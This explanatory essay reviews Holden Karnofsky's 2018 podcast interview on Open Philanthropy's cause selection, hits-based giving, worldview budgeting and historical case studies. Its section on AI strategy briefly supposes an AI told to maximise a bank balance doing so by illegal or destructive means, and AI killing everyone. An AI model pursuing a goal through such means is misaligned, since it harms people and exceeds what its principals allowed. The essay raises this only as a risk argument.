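# Holden Karnofsky's 2018 interview on hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy's plan and AI careers

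## The 2018 interview and the funder behind it

Wiblin and Harris's *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (2018) is the 21st episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Robert Wiblin, then research director of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do a lot of good with their careers, interviews Holden Karnofsky for more than two hours. Karnofsky was then executive director of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that helped Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, give away a multibillion-dollar fortune. He and Wiblin discuss how a philanthropist should choose problems, why a funder can succeed even if most of its grants fail ("hits-based giving"), and why more people should work on the risks of advanced AI.

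The episode came out on 27 February 2018, timed to a hiring round at Open Philanthropy, as Wiblin told listeners at the start. He also disclosed that Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and said he didn't think this had changed anything about the interview, though listeners had no way to check that. Karnofsky says in the episode that people who hope for a grant stop criticising the person who can give them one, and Wiblin was in that position too, because his employer depended on the same money. Wiblin did press him on some points, including the weakest part of his method for dividing up the money, but 80,000 Hours was still a friendly outlet helping its main funder's adviser to recruit.

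### From GiveWell to Open Philanthropy

While working at a hedge fund, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld tried to find out which charities would help the most people with the few thousand dollars a year they had to give. They couldn't find the answer in existing charity ratings, foundations told them little, and some charities resented being asked. In 2007 they quit and started GiveWell with money from former co-workers. GiveWell looks for charities with strong evidence, a low cost per person helped and room to use more money, and it publishes the full case for each one. By 2018 donors were sending about $100 million a year to charities on its recommendation, mostly to improve health and reduce poverty in the poorest countries.

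Tuna and Moskovitz had the same question and far more money to give. GiveWell set up a project for them, GiveWell Labs, which grew into Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky says that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy ended up with opposite philosophies in some ways. GiveWell backs what is proven and explains why in public, while Open Philanthropy looked for risky projects that might take decades and that no other funder was placed to support. It often couldn't fully explain these grants, because they depended on information that people share only with someone they trust, such as who in a field is good, what the field lacks and how to deal with political opponents. Karnofsky accepted the drawback that outsiders have a harder time scrutinising Open Philanthropy's reasoning than GiveWell's.

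Open Philanthropy's recommended grants rose from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2016, according to *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, an annual review from Coefficient Giving, which now carries on Open Philanthropy's work. At the time of the interview, about 20 staff were giving away between $100 million and $200 million a year, or $5 million to $10 million per staff member. Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to spend the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes and leave no endowment, so annual giving had to rise, but Karnofsky wanted to learn more from the existing grants first.

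### Choosing the causes

Karnofsky says experienced foundations often tell new donors to start with whatever they care about and hire people they already trust. He thinks this is close to backwards. The choice of cause, whether homelessness in the donor's home town, criminal justice nationwide or the risks of AI, may account for almost all of the difference in how much good the money does, and the causes with the most immediate appeal already attract the most donors.

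Open Philanthropy therefore spent about two years on the choice alone. Staff began with a long list. Under global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could derail civilisation, they wrote down everything they had heard of, from asteroids and pandemics to geomagnetic storms. Each entry got a shallow investigation: a couple of conversations with experts and a couple of papers, to find out how likely a catastrophe was, who else was working on it and what a funder could add. The more promising ones got a deeper look. Staff then rated causes in spreadsheets on three criteria:

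- Importance: how many would benefit from a success, and by how much.
- Neglectedness: how little money and effort others already put in.
- Tractability: how realistic a success was within a reasonable time.

The first two criteria often conflict, since many of the most important problems already have plenty of money. Karnofsky describes the exercise as systematic but not very quantitative, and the ratings alone did not determine which causes Open Philanthropy chose. It gives each cause to a program officer, an expert who leads the grantmaking with considerable freedom, and it could not fully enter a cause until it had found the right person. The final list therefore depended partly on whom it managed to hire.

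This led to four major causes. Criminal justice reform in the United States looked winnable because states and localities make most of the decisions and both parties had some interest in smaller prison populations. Farm animal welfare had few funders, and moving hens out of battery cages cost companies only a few cents per dozen eggs. The other two causes were global catastrophic risks from pandemics, including engineered ones, and from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also funded scientific research, such as work on gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population) to eradicate malaria. Smaller programmes covered climate change and other areas of US policy. It also funded effective altruism, the movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good, with 80,000 Hours among the recipients. Global health was not on the list because Karnofsky doubted he could easily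 beat GiveWell's recommended charities.

In retrospect, Karnofsky saw two reasons why other donors had left these opportunities open. Some causes help prisoners, chickens or others whose interests most wealthy people give little weight; he calls the willingness to give them weight "radical empathy". Others concern rare events that could change the whole future but that governments and companies have little incentive to worry about.

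### The last dollar

After choosing its causes, a funder still has to decide whether to approve each grant. Suppose a program officer proposes spending $100,000. If the funder declines, the money will be spent at the very end instead. So the grant is worth making only if it does more good than the last $100,000 the funder will ever spend. Open Philanthropy called this the "last dollar" question.

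At first it had a workable answer, which Karnofsky (2016) describes in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*. The previous year's rule was to recommend up to 5% of the available capital annually, and only for grants that looked better than giving cash to some of the poorest people in the world, as the charity GiveDirectly does. Cash transfers can absorb billions of dollars at any time, so they set a minimum value for money saved for later. A grant that mainly benefited Americans had to produce more than $100 of benefit per dollar spent. GiveWell's other top charities met the standard because they were estimated at three to seven times the value of cash.

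By the end of 2016 Karnofsky suspected that the floor was far too low. He could imagine four ways in which there might later be a much better use for billions of dollars. The interests of future generations might turn out to outweigh everything else, or the interests of animals might. Work on AI or pandemics might become able to absorb huge sums. Or something nobody had thought of might come up. As a rough illustration, he gave each an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a gift to GiveWell's top charities. The chance that at least one happens is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Since 0.34 × 5 is 1.7, saving the money would on average do 1.7 times as much good as giving it to those charities, even if the last dollar is worthless in all the other cases.

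The whole argument depends on the 10% figures. If each were 5%, the chance would fall to about 19% and the product to roughly 0.93, and the answer would then depend on what the last dollar buys when none of the four comes true. Karnofsky called his view a "very tentative, unstable guess" and conceded that it gave very little guidance on particular grants. Yet a change of mind could move over $100 million a year towards or away from GiveWell's charities. Part of his response was to revisit the split about once a year and make any cuts slowly, so that grantees and other donors could plan.

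In the interview he uses chickens to explain the difficulty. Suppose $1,000 can help either one person or 1,000 chickens, by the same amount each. The chicken grant does 100 times as much good if a chicken counts for 10% of a person, but no good if a chicken counts for nothing. The two grants are equal only if a chicken counts for exactly 0.1% of a person, and there is no reason to expect that to be the true value.

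Estimates for actual grants follow the same pattern. Karnofsky notes in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that some people give chickens essentially no moral weight, while others give them 1–10% of a human's or more. For someone who values a human 10 to 100 times as much as a chicken, he estimates that campaigns for food companies to treat chickens better are 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as GiveWell's top charities. On those figures, the campaigns and the charities are equally valuable only if one human counts for about 10,000 chickens.

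Averaging over one's doubts doesn't fix the method. Suppose a donor is 90% sure that chickens count for nothing and sees a 10% chance that they count for a tenth as much as a person. The average weight is 1%, and in the $1,000 example the chicken grant still comes out ten times better. A donor who followed this calculation would give all the money to chickens because of a view they think is probably false. The same thing can happen with the long-term future, because the people who might one day live far outnumber everyone alive.

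### Dividing the money among worldviews

Open Philanthropy declined to follow the arithmetic to that conclusion. In January 2018 it proposed splitting its capital into buckets, each run according to a different "worldview", or set of views about whose welfare counts and how to estimate it. One bucket would serve the long-term future, a second would serve people alive now or soon, and a third would also focus on the near term but give serious weight to animals. Staff could then compare chicken grants with other chicken grants and leave the comparison between species to a separate decision about the size of the buckets.

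Karnofsky's reasons were partly that he thought Open Philanthropy had unusually good opportunities in all three areas and didn't want to abandon any of them. He also distrusted a method that would push a foundation into radically unconventional giving because of moral weights that somebody had more or less made up. The drawback is that, whichever worldview is right, a good part of the money goes to causes that worldview wouldn't favor.

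Wiblin objected that the buckets are arbitrary. Someone could just as well list people in the 22nd, 23rd and 24th centuries separately, or divide those alive today by country. If having three buckets makes a third each feel like the natural starting point, then whoever draws up the list partly decides how the money is divided.

Karnofsky largely agreed. He said "worldview" was a fuzzy idea that he had no clean philosophical way to define. He drew the lines where he felt torn, and he felt torn over chickens but not over the 25th century versus the 26th. He also considered practical matters, such as the risk that a funder giving only to animal causes would look so idiosyncratic that other philanthropists might learn nothing from its example. When Wiblin asked whether he started from an even split, he said that his intuition tended to start there and that he then tried to correct it. He might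 ask which view he would hold after far more reflection, arrive at 70/30 or 80/20, and then adjust for how much was at stake if each view was true and how good the available grants were.

This rules out the silly cases, since nobody is torn between adjacent centuries, but it doesn't remove the anchoring. A person who felt pulled four ways would begin at a quarter each and need larger corrections to reach the same split. Karnofsky's main defence was that most philanthropists never ask the question at all.

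Wiblin also wondered whether the exact split mattered much. He reasoned that if the best grants in small fields like AI safety run out quickly, any split that covers them will capture most of the value. Karnofsky thought this view had been sensible at first but was becoming less so, because Open Philanthropy was funding the growth of those fields and would have more to fund in them later. He thought the allocation question might take decades to resolve. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* described the work as "quite complex" and likely to need many years.

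### Since 2018

Karnofsky no longer works at Open Philanthropy. He became co-chief executive, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Holden Karnofsky* he took leave in 2023 and returned as director of AI strategy. He left in April 2024 for a visiting post at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In January 2025 he joined the technical staff of the AI company Anthropic, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. In May 2026, the profile *Holden Karnofsky* from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center still listed him at Anthropic, working mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary commitments on managing the risks of more capable models. The Carnegie Endowment discloses in its biography of him that he has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, which is relevant when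 weighing his more recent views on AI.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. The new name marked a turn towards other donors, who could now contribute to its former programmes through pooled funds. It had already raised $125 million from twelve partners to fight lead poisoning (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It still picks causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), chief executive Alexander Berger reported that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, up by more than half on the year before and at least five times the rate Karnofsky cited in the interview. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures. Berger also wrote that the organisation still faced some zero-sum budget choices between worldviews.

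In 2018 Open Philanthropy mostly left global health to GiveWell. The field now gets some of Open Philanthropy's largest commitments, though still through GiveWell. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell's grants totaled $418 million in 2025 and forecasts a total near or above $1 billion for 2026. With the commitments described in Reid (2026), *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have pledged $4.5 billion over three years to GiveWell's recommendations. Part of the reason is a different answer to the last-dollar question. Reid expects many more donors to enter global health, which would make each life saved more expensive, so a dollar held back would buy less than a dollar spent now.

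## Hits-based giving and the history used to support it

Karnofsky set out hits-based giving in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. He suspected that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes account for a large share of the good donors do. A funder who believes this should be willing to back projects that are more than 90% likely to fail, as long as success would be big enough. He compares grants by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. In his example, one $1 million grant will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. Another has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he would rate them as equally promising.

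Karnofsky said he was agnostic about risk itself, but he expected the best opportunities to be risky. He thought GiveWell's demand for strong evidence would rule out most of the biggest hits, because good evidence for an idea usually arrives only after other people have put a lot of money into it. For similar reasons, he was willing to act before experts agreed and to get involved in political fights, though he would take it as a bad sign if no experienced person shared his view.

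A funder could use this policy to excuse almost any grant. Karnofsky admitted that a hits-based funder will often look overconfident and underinformed, and will run a real risk of being both. He answered that a funder can bet on an unpopular idea while admitting uncertainty, studying the case against it, thinking through the worst plausible outcome and refusing to deceive or coerce anyone to advance it. These practices separate the approach from recklessness, but a funder can follow them all and still waste the money. The approach works only if hits are large and frequent enough to make up for the failures, if philanthropists can find good projects that governments won't fund, and if it's worth making grants that the funder can't fully explain.

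### How many hits a funder needs

In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky imagines ten grants, each with a 90% chance of failing and a 10% chance of being a huge hit. He says you might get nine miserable failures and one success that justifies the whole portfolio. One hit is the average result, but if the grants are independent, even a funder who has judged every grant correctly has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting no hits. It takes 29 such grants to have a 95% chance of at least one hit.

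It is also generous to assume the grants are independent, because ten grants in a new field may all depend on the same belief about which problem matters or which approach will work. In the extreme case, where they all succeed or fail together, the chance of no hits is 90%.

The size of the hit matters just as much. To beat ten safe grants of the same size, the one success has to be worth more than ten of them. If the true chance of success is 2% and not 10%, it has to be worth more than fifty. The trouble is that a funder could make this mistake and not notice for a long time:

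| | True chance 10% | True chance 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe grants a hit must be worth to break even | 10 | 50 |
| Average number of hits in 30 grants | 3 | 0.6 |
| Chance of no hits in 30 grants | 4% | 55% |
| Chance of exactly one hit in 30 grants | 14% | 33% |

Suppose a hit does as much good as 20 safe grants. If each risky grant has a 10% chance of being a hit, thirty of them do as much good on average as 60 safe grants, but at 2% they do only as much as 12. Now suppose a funder has made thirty risky grants and exactly one was a hit. That result is more than twice as likely at a 2% success rate as at 10%, even though the hit would feel like vindication.

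Peter Wildeford, a writer in the effective altruism movement, raised a related worry in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016). He argued that with poor selection, the approach turns into random giving, which does about as much good as the average project, and that the average project may well be worse than GiveWell's top charities. He also doubted the comparison with venture capital, which funds start-ups in the hope that a few become huge. The famous successes there may be the survivors of a strategy that usually fails, and incentives are worse in the nonprofit world. The arithmetic shows that hits-based giving could work, but whether it does depends on how often hits occur and how large they are. Karnofsky looked to the history of philanthropy for evidence on both.

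### The Green Revolution

Karnofsky thinks philanthropists have an advantage at this kind of bet. Governments have far more money, but they mostly fund things society already accepts, while a private donor can support ideas that are unproven, unpopular or decades from producing results. His main example is the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat, rice and maize through Asia and Latin America from the 1960s.

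The Green Revolution started in Mexico. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation’s Mexican Agriculture Program, 1943-1965*, an official at the foundation lobbied for a farming programme there throughout the 1930s without success. Then the Second World War forced the foundation to abandon its projects in Europe and Asia. Henry Wallace, the US vice president and an experienced corn breeder, told the foundation's president that better yields of corn and beans would do more for Mexico than anything else. In 1941 three professors drove 5,000 miles in a station wagon to survey the country's farms. In 1943 the foundation signed an agreement with the Mexican government, which set up a new department to coordinate the programme and donated 150 acres for experiments.

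The staff collected over 800 Mexican varieties of corn, distributed the best ones to farmers who didn't have them, and crossed those to get better ones. Mexico was self-sufficient in corn by 1948 and in wheat by 1956. Norman Borlaug, a plant pathologist on the team, halved the time needed to breed a new wheat variety by moving seed between two regions with different growing seasons. He then crossed his wheats with a dwarf variety. Tall wheat topples over when farmers fertilise it heavily, but dwarf wheat stays upright and uses the extra nutrients.

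India took up the new wheat in the 1960s. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation’s Agriculture Program in India, 1950s-1960s* recounts that the Indian and Pakistani governments invited Borlaug to assess their crops in 1963. After good trials, India ordered 18,000 tons of seed for over $2.5 million, then the largest seed purchase in the world. By 1968 the harvest was so big that farmers struggled to find the labour to bring it in.

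Karnofsky is fair to say that the Green Revolution "really started with a foundation". His claim that it wasn't the sort of thing a government would necessarily have funded is harder to accept. An American vice president urged the foundation on, and the Mexican government was its partner from the beginning. The dwarf wheat descended from Norin 10, which a breeder at a Japanese experimental station had developed by 1935 and an agronomist with the US occupation forces collected after the war. National aid agencies then joined the Ford and Rockefeller foundations in paying for the international research centres that bred most of the later varieties. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) attributes the agencies' interest partly to the Cold War, since Western governments feared revolution in the Asian countryside. The history supports a narrower claim, that a foundation can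 move first and governments can then spread the result. That's still a good reason to be a philanthropist, but the foundation can't take all the credit for the outcome.

It isn't clear that the Mexican programme was a long shot either. Karnofsky said at a 2017 event that any proof offered to the Rockefeller Foundation that the research would work would have been wrong (GiveWell, 2017). But Gary Toenniessen, who worked on agriculture at the foundation for more than four decades, writes in *A Practitioner's History of the Green Revolution* (2016) that the Mexico team drew on half a century of agricultural research and farmer training in the United States. Nobody could have predicted the scale of what followed, but the chance of growing more corn in Mexico was surely much better than 10%.

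### Did it save a billion lives?

In the interview, Karnofsky mentions estimates that the new crops and what came from them prevented a billion deaths from starvation. His 2016 essay takes the figure from Wikipedia. Econlib (2014) calls it an apparent exaggeration and points out that India's entire population in 1971 was 548 million. History News Network's *Norman Borlaug's Complicated Legacy* says that writers who credit Borlaug with saving billions of lives cite no data and rely on 1960s forecasts that hundreds of millions of people would starve. If those forecasts were wrong, most of those people would not have starved even without the new crops.

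Some critics go further. Glenn Davis Stone, in African Arguments' *New research further debunks legend of the Green Revolution*, argues that India's wheat boom came mainly from a government decision to pay farmers more for wheat. Farmers planted more of it and less of other crops, and total production of food grains grew no faster than it had before. Meanwhile the fertiliser needed to grow an average ton of food rose from 8 kg in 1965 to 44 kg in 1980. Scholars and practitioners disagree about the Green Revolution more than about almost any other philanthropic project, as the editors of HistPhil, a history blog that Open Philanthropy supported, remarked when they introduced Harwood's *Was the Green Revolution a Humanitarian Undertaking?*

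Stone compares India's growth before and after the new seeds arrived, which doesn't show what would have happened without them. Gollin and his co-authors estimated the seeds' effect using the fact that breeders released improved varieties of different crops at different times. Across 90 developing countries, they compared yields of crops that already had new varieties with yields of crops that didn't, then compared how countries fared depending on which crops they already grew. They estimate that the new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010, and that a ten-year delay would have left income per person in the developing world 17% lower in 2010. They also estimate that the delay would have left the population 223 million larger, because families had fewer children as yields and incomes rose. By these estimates, the Green Revolution made people much better off without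 making the population larger than it would otherwise have been, so "lives saved" is a strange way to summarize its effect.

The best evidence on deaths is for infants. *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues, 2020) combines records of about 600,000 births in 37 countries with estimates of how far the new crop varieties had spread in each locality. Infant mortality in the sample fell from 18% in the early 1960s to 8% in the late 1990s, and the paper attributes 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points of the decline to the new crops. The effect is large in Latin America and South Asia but not statistically significant for sub-Saharan Africa on its own. UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* converts the result into 3 to 6 million infant deaths averted a year by 2000, and more than 100 million in total.

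The estimate of 100 million infant lives saved is a tenth of the famous billion, but it's still enough for Karnofsky's purposes. If the Rockefeller Foundation deserves only 10% of the credit, its share is 10 million infant lives. Karnofsky says GiveWell's charities avert an infant death for every few thousand dollars. At $3,000 each, the same result would cost $30 billion, enough to pay for a great many failed projects. The Green Revolution is therefore good evidence that hits can be very large, even without the billion figure.

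### The pill and the conservative legal movement

The contraceptive pill fits the claim about governments better. In the early 1950s the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger went to Katharine McCormick, a biologist and wealthy supporter of women's rights, about the scientist Gregory Pincus, who had been studying fertility in rabbits. McCormick paid for the research. Karnofsky's essay cites Jonathan Eig's book *The Birth of the Pill*, which credits her as the sole funder of the crucial early work. Contraception was so controversial that governments and other funders avoided funding research on it. When the pill first went on sale, the manufacturer could market it only for menstrual disorders, with a warning that it prevented pregnancy, which Karnofsky says effectively served as the advertisement.

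Wiblin and Harris introduce the story with a $40,000 research cheque, which makes the bet sound cheaper than it was. McCormick went on paying for years, and the usual estimate of her total is around $2 million. That was still a tiny sum for what it bought. It is harder to say how long the world would have waited without her. Drug companies were already making synthetic hormones of the kind Pincus needed, so somebody would probably have developed a pill eventually. Wiblin and Harris claim only that the breakthrough wouldn't have happened when it did, which seems right. If she brought it forward by a decade, her funding was a huge hit, but it was a much smaller one if she brought it forward by only two years.

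Karnofsky also cites the conservative legal movement as an example. This is the network of scholars, student societies and law firms that American conservatives built from the 1970s. His source is Steven Teles's book *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, which argues that donors spent a lot of money on long-term goals without any way to predict success, and ended up changing how the legal profession works. Karnofsky told Wiblin that some people think the result is amazing and others think it's terrible.

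In 2022 a Supreme Court majority with close ties to that movement ended the constitutional right to abortion. People who see McCormick's gift as a triumph for women's freedom will probably see this as a disaster, while many of the movement's supporters would call it their greatest victory. Karnofsky notes in his essay that he chose his examples for the size of their impact, whether or not it was positive. That's reasonable if the aim is to show that donors can change the world, but an expected-value calculation has to subtract the harmful hits. A funder that seeks out big, controversial changes will sometimes produce a big change for the worse, which does more damage than wasting the grant. Karnofsky does tell funders to consider the worst plausible case, but the ten-grant example leaves it out.

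Karnofsky concedes the obvious objection to all three stories, that he picked them because they succeeded. He tells Wiblin that the case studies "are cherry-picked" and that many came from a book of about a hundred philanthropic successes. In a footnote to the 2016 essay, he accepts that there may be survivorship bias but adds that he wasn't choosing from a vast number of donors. He says that before their big gifts, each of these philanthropists would probably have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent people interested in their issue.

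The footnote helps less than he suggests. McCormick may have been one of only a few major donors interested in birth control, but birth control is on the list of successes because the pill worked. Someone would also have to count the short lists of donors for all the issues where the money achieved nothing. A collection of successes can show how big hits get but not how often they happen, and the table above shows how much depends on that frequency.

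### Grants the funder can't explain

Karnofsky believes that the best opportunities often depend on knowledge that takes years to acquire. If staff have to persuade an outsider of every grant, they'll favor grants that are easy to explain, which other funders will probably have found already. He worried that this was happening at Open Philanthropy, where staff might avoid a promising grant because they expected it to be hard to justify on the website. So he had staff argue for grants internally and other people write the public explanations after approval.

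He also limited how far program officers had to persuade him. Under the 50/40/10 rule, an officer with a $20 million portfolio would aim to put $10 million into grants that Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, the two people who approved grants, believed in strongly enough to defend. Another $8 million could go to grants they could imagine agreeing with if they knew more. The last $2 million was at the officer's discretion. At the GiveWell event Karnofsky described his attitude to these grants as "I don't understand why you think it's good, we're making it anyway." The officer sent a very short email about each one, and the money went out unless someone raised a serious concern within 24 hours.

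This makes accountability difficult, because if even the approvers don't understand a grant, nobody outside can tell whether the officer has rare insight or is just helping friends. Karnofsky acknowledged that program officers were sometimes friends with the people best suited to be their grantees, and that he himself lived with friends from the effective altruism movement. He refused to require friends to recuse themselves, because he'd lose advice from some of the people whose judgement he valued most. A note added to the essay says that in August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it funds.

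Karnofsky replies that the process is open in other ways. Officers had to disclose relevant relationships to the decision-makers, write down the best case against each grant, and predict, with probabilities, what it would achieve. The public would get the main pros and cons and the premises behind the decision, if not a full argument. The rule also limits the grants that are hardest to explain to a tenth of the money.

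These checks let Karnofsky and Tuna monitor a program officer, but they help outsiders much less in judging Karnofsky and Tuna themselves. The predictions are the most promising check for outsiders, who can see whether a forecast came true without understanding why an officer liked the grant. However, they can only do this if the funder publishes the scores.

### The record so far

Karnofsky told Wiblin in 2018 that philanthropy usually needs five to twenty years to show results, so he wasn't yet demanding hits. He did name one "early hit". Open Philanthropy had funded campaigns to make companies stop buying eggs from caged hens, and shortly afterwards many American grocers and fast-food chains pledged to stop. He was careful not to claim too much credit, since campaigners had already won a few pledges and had momentum. Like the corn programme in Mexico, this was a bet with fairly good odds,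 and it was a large one. Wildeford calculated that cage-free campaigns made up 12.5% of what Open Philanthropy had given by late 2016, excluding money for GiveWell's charities.

Wildeford thought the campaigns might turn out better than GiveWell's top charities, but only if companies kept their promises without campaigners having to spend much more. Companies have partly kept them. By the end of 2024, roughly 40% of American laying hens lived outside cages, up from about 10% in 2016. Many companies had promised to finish by 2025, so the industry was well behind, and part of the increase came from laws in California and other states. Even so, tens of millions of hens a year have left cages for a few million dollars in early grants. The size of that hit depends on how much moral weight a chicken has, which Open Philanthropy never settled.

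One hit doesn't show how often hits-based grants succeed. Wildeford wanted to measure this from history by taking the ten largest foundations between 1975 and 2000, adding up the value of their biggest successes, dividing by everything they spent, and checking whether the result beat giving cash to poor people. Karnofsky's case studies couldn't provide this comparison. Wildeford offered $1,500, later $2,000, to anyone who would do it. In a more detailed version, he and a colleague would have ranked 40 grants from risk-taking and evidence-driven funders without knowing which kind of funder had made each one. Unfortunately, he gave up in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually started after 2000.

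In 2022 Open Philanthropy published accuracy scores for several hundred forecasts staff had made when recommending grants. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, meaning that things staff called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time, but staff were overconfident when they called something at least 90% likely. Few foundations publish this much, and the results are mildly reassuring about the judgement behind the grants. But many of the forecasts concerned near-term matters, such as whether a grantee would hire staff or finish a project on time, and a program officer could get nearly all of these right without ever funding a hit.

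## The case for AI strategy as a neglected field

Karnofsky's case for working on AI depended on a forecast that nobody can check yet. He told Wiblin and Harris there was at least a 10% chance that within 20 years somebody would build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That chance was high enough for him because he was already making grants that he expected to fail nine times in ten.

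Karnofsky reasoned that people have reshaped the planet mainly by inventing things. If a computer could read scientific papers, propose experiments and learn from the results faster than people can, new technologies would arrive faster. The AI wouldn't have to match people at everything, as long as it was good at science.

He saw two ways this could go badly. One is misuse. A state that got such AI first might gain enormous power over the others. He compared this to the start of the Cold War, when a couple of countries were ahead of everyone else in one branch of science. The other is an accident, in which developers give a powerful system a goal that doesn't quite match what they want. An AI told to maximise the money in a bank account might do it in clever but illegal or destructive ways. A goal like stopping other AIs from causing trouble is even harder to specify, because nobody knows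 how to write it as a score.

Only a small fringe of researchers worked on AI accidents, and some policy analysts studied AI and unemployment, but Karnofsky was still looking for people who would spend their careers on AI strategy, which most people now call AI governance. It covers what happens when one country pulls far ahead in AI, and what governments could agree to beforehand. He wanted to fund a field so that hundreds or thousands of people would already have spent years on the problem when the technology arrived. He didn't think anyone could plan for it in detail before it existed.

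The argument depends on more than the 10% chance of transformative AI. Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that an early field of experts would have a 1% chance of preventing that. Multiplying the three gives one in 10,000, which for eight billion people is 800,000 lives in expectation. At $3,000 a life, GiveWell's charities would need $2.4 billion to save as many. But if the experts' chance of success is 0.01%, the figures drop to 8,000 lives and $24 million. That chance represents tractability, which Karnofsky said he was less sure of than importance or neglectedness, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

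### Why universities left the gap

When Karnofsky heard about a neglected problem, he asked which institution should already be handling it. Companies work for customers, and think tanks mostly for governments. Universities are the natural home for intellectual work that no client demands, and he used to assume that academics had covered nearly everything. By 2018 he thought they were mostly rewarded for finding something new and would get much less credit for carefully pulling together existing knowledge to help with a decision.

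His example came from criminal justice. When Open Philanthropy began funding campaigns to reduce the number of Americans in prison, it asked its researcher David Roodman to check whether success might increase crime (*Reasonable Doubt*, 2017). His full review, *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (2017), covers three dozen studies. He obtained or reconstructed the data and code for eight of them, found significant problems with the methods in seven, and came to a very different reading of four. His best estimate was that releasing more people would have no net effect on crime outside prison. He concluded that longer sentences hardly deter anyone, and that prison tends to make people commit more crimes after release, which offsets the crimes they can't commit outside while locked up.

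*The Roodman Replication* (2017), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Roodman's work "absolutely tremendous". Karnofsky said that many journals had nevertheless rejected it, starting with the most prestigious. He attributed this to academic taste, since Roodman had no new method and no new theory of why people commit crimes.

That's one paper, and Karnofsky didn't quote the editors' reasons. They might also have been wary of a review from a funder that was already paying for the reforms it discussed. Wiblin pointed out that academics publish many practical papers on questions like whether chocolate prevents cancer. Karnofsky replied that such work has low prestige and is often badly done, and that good critical reviews of it are even rarer. This seems too sweeping for medicine, where systematic reviews are respected and well cited, but it's plausible for many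 other fields.

The prison example also fits AI strategy imperfectly, because Roodman had three dozen studies to scrutinize, while someone starting on AI strategy in 2018 had very little literature to review. Karnofsky explained that shortage separately. He said that universities are set up to produce breakthroughs, and hardly anyone in them is paid to consider how to prepare for one that may be coming. A forecast of what AI will be able to do, and when, matters a great deal to a funder but would do little for an academic career.

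### Siding with a minority of experts

A funder who thinks whole institutions are missing something needs a way to avoid fooling itself. Karnofsky was willing to take an unpopular position when three conditions held. Someone who understood the subject as well as anyone had to make an argument that made sense to him, the issue had to be important, and he had to have a decent explanation for why others would reject the argument even if it were true. As with any hits-based grant, he took it as a bad sign if nobody with real expertise agreed with him.

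Karnofsky had already got this wrong once, in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012). There he criticised a small organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. He thought its claims were wrong and poorly argued, and that its work might even increase the danger. He objected, among other things, that people could avoid the dangers of an "agent" that acts by itself if they built AI as a "tool" that gives advice, the way a map application suggests a route. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or hadn't been clearly answered in the institute's writing. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favour.

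Karnofsky had doubted the institute's worries mainly because he couldn't find anyone who both shared them and knew AI systems deeply. He assumed that the experts had a good counterargument, even if they hadn't bothered to write it down. Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he now took the risk much more seriously. He had got to know more AI researchers and no longer thought they had a strong unwritten counterargument. He told Wiblin that building AI systems all day is a different job from thinking about what future ones might do. He still disagreed with some of the institute's specific claims, but gave it a lot of credit for seeing the alignment problem early. The tool objection is also weaker now that companies compete to sell agents.

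Karnofsky deserves credit for changing his mind, but he did so partly by changing whom he counted as an expert, and the rule is weak because a funder can always do that. Wiblin raised a similar worry, that people with odd views always have a story about why everyone else rejects them. Karnofsky agreed that a story is never enough. He tried to work out in some detail what each kind of institution does well and badly, but admitted that he did this less formally than he wanted.

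### How philanthropists have grown fields

Muehlhauser later joined Open Philanthropy, where he studied how donors had helped other young fields. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* presents his 2017 findings. He chose cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk. He found that donors had usually tried the obvious things, such as fellowships, professorships, conferences and research centers, and that these often worked.

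Geriatrics is the clearest success among Muehlhauser's cases. In the early 1980s the John A. Hartford Foundation dropped most of its other work to concentrate on medicine for old people. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. It paid for research, new centers and the training of doctors, nurses and social workers, and it helped get questions about geriatrics into licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach it. Muehlhauser had little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the money. But geriatrics started with advantages that AI strategy lacked. It already had journals, textbooks and professional societies when Hartford arrived, and everyone could see that the population was ageing.

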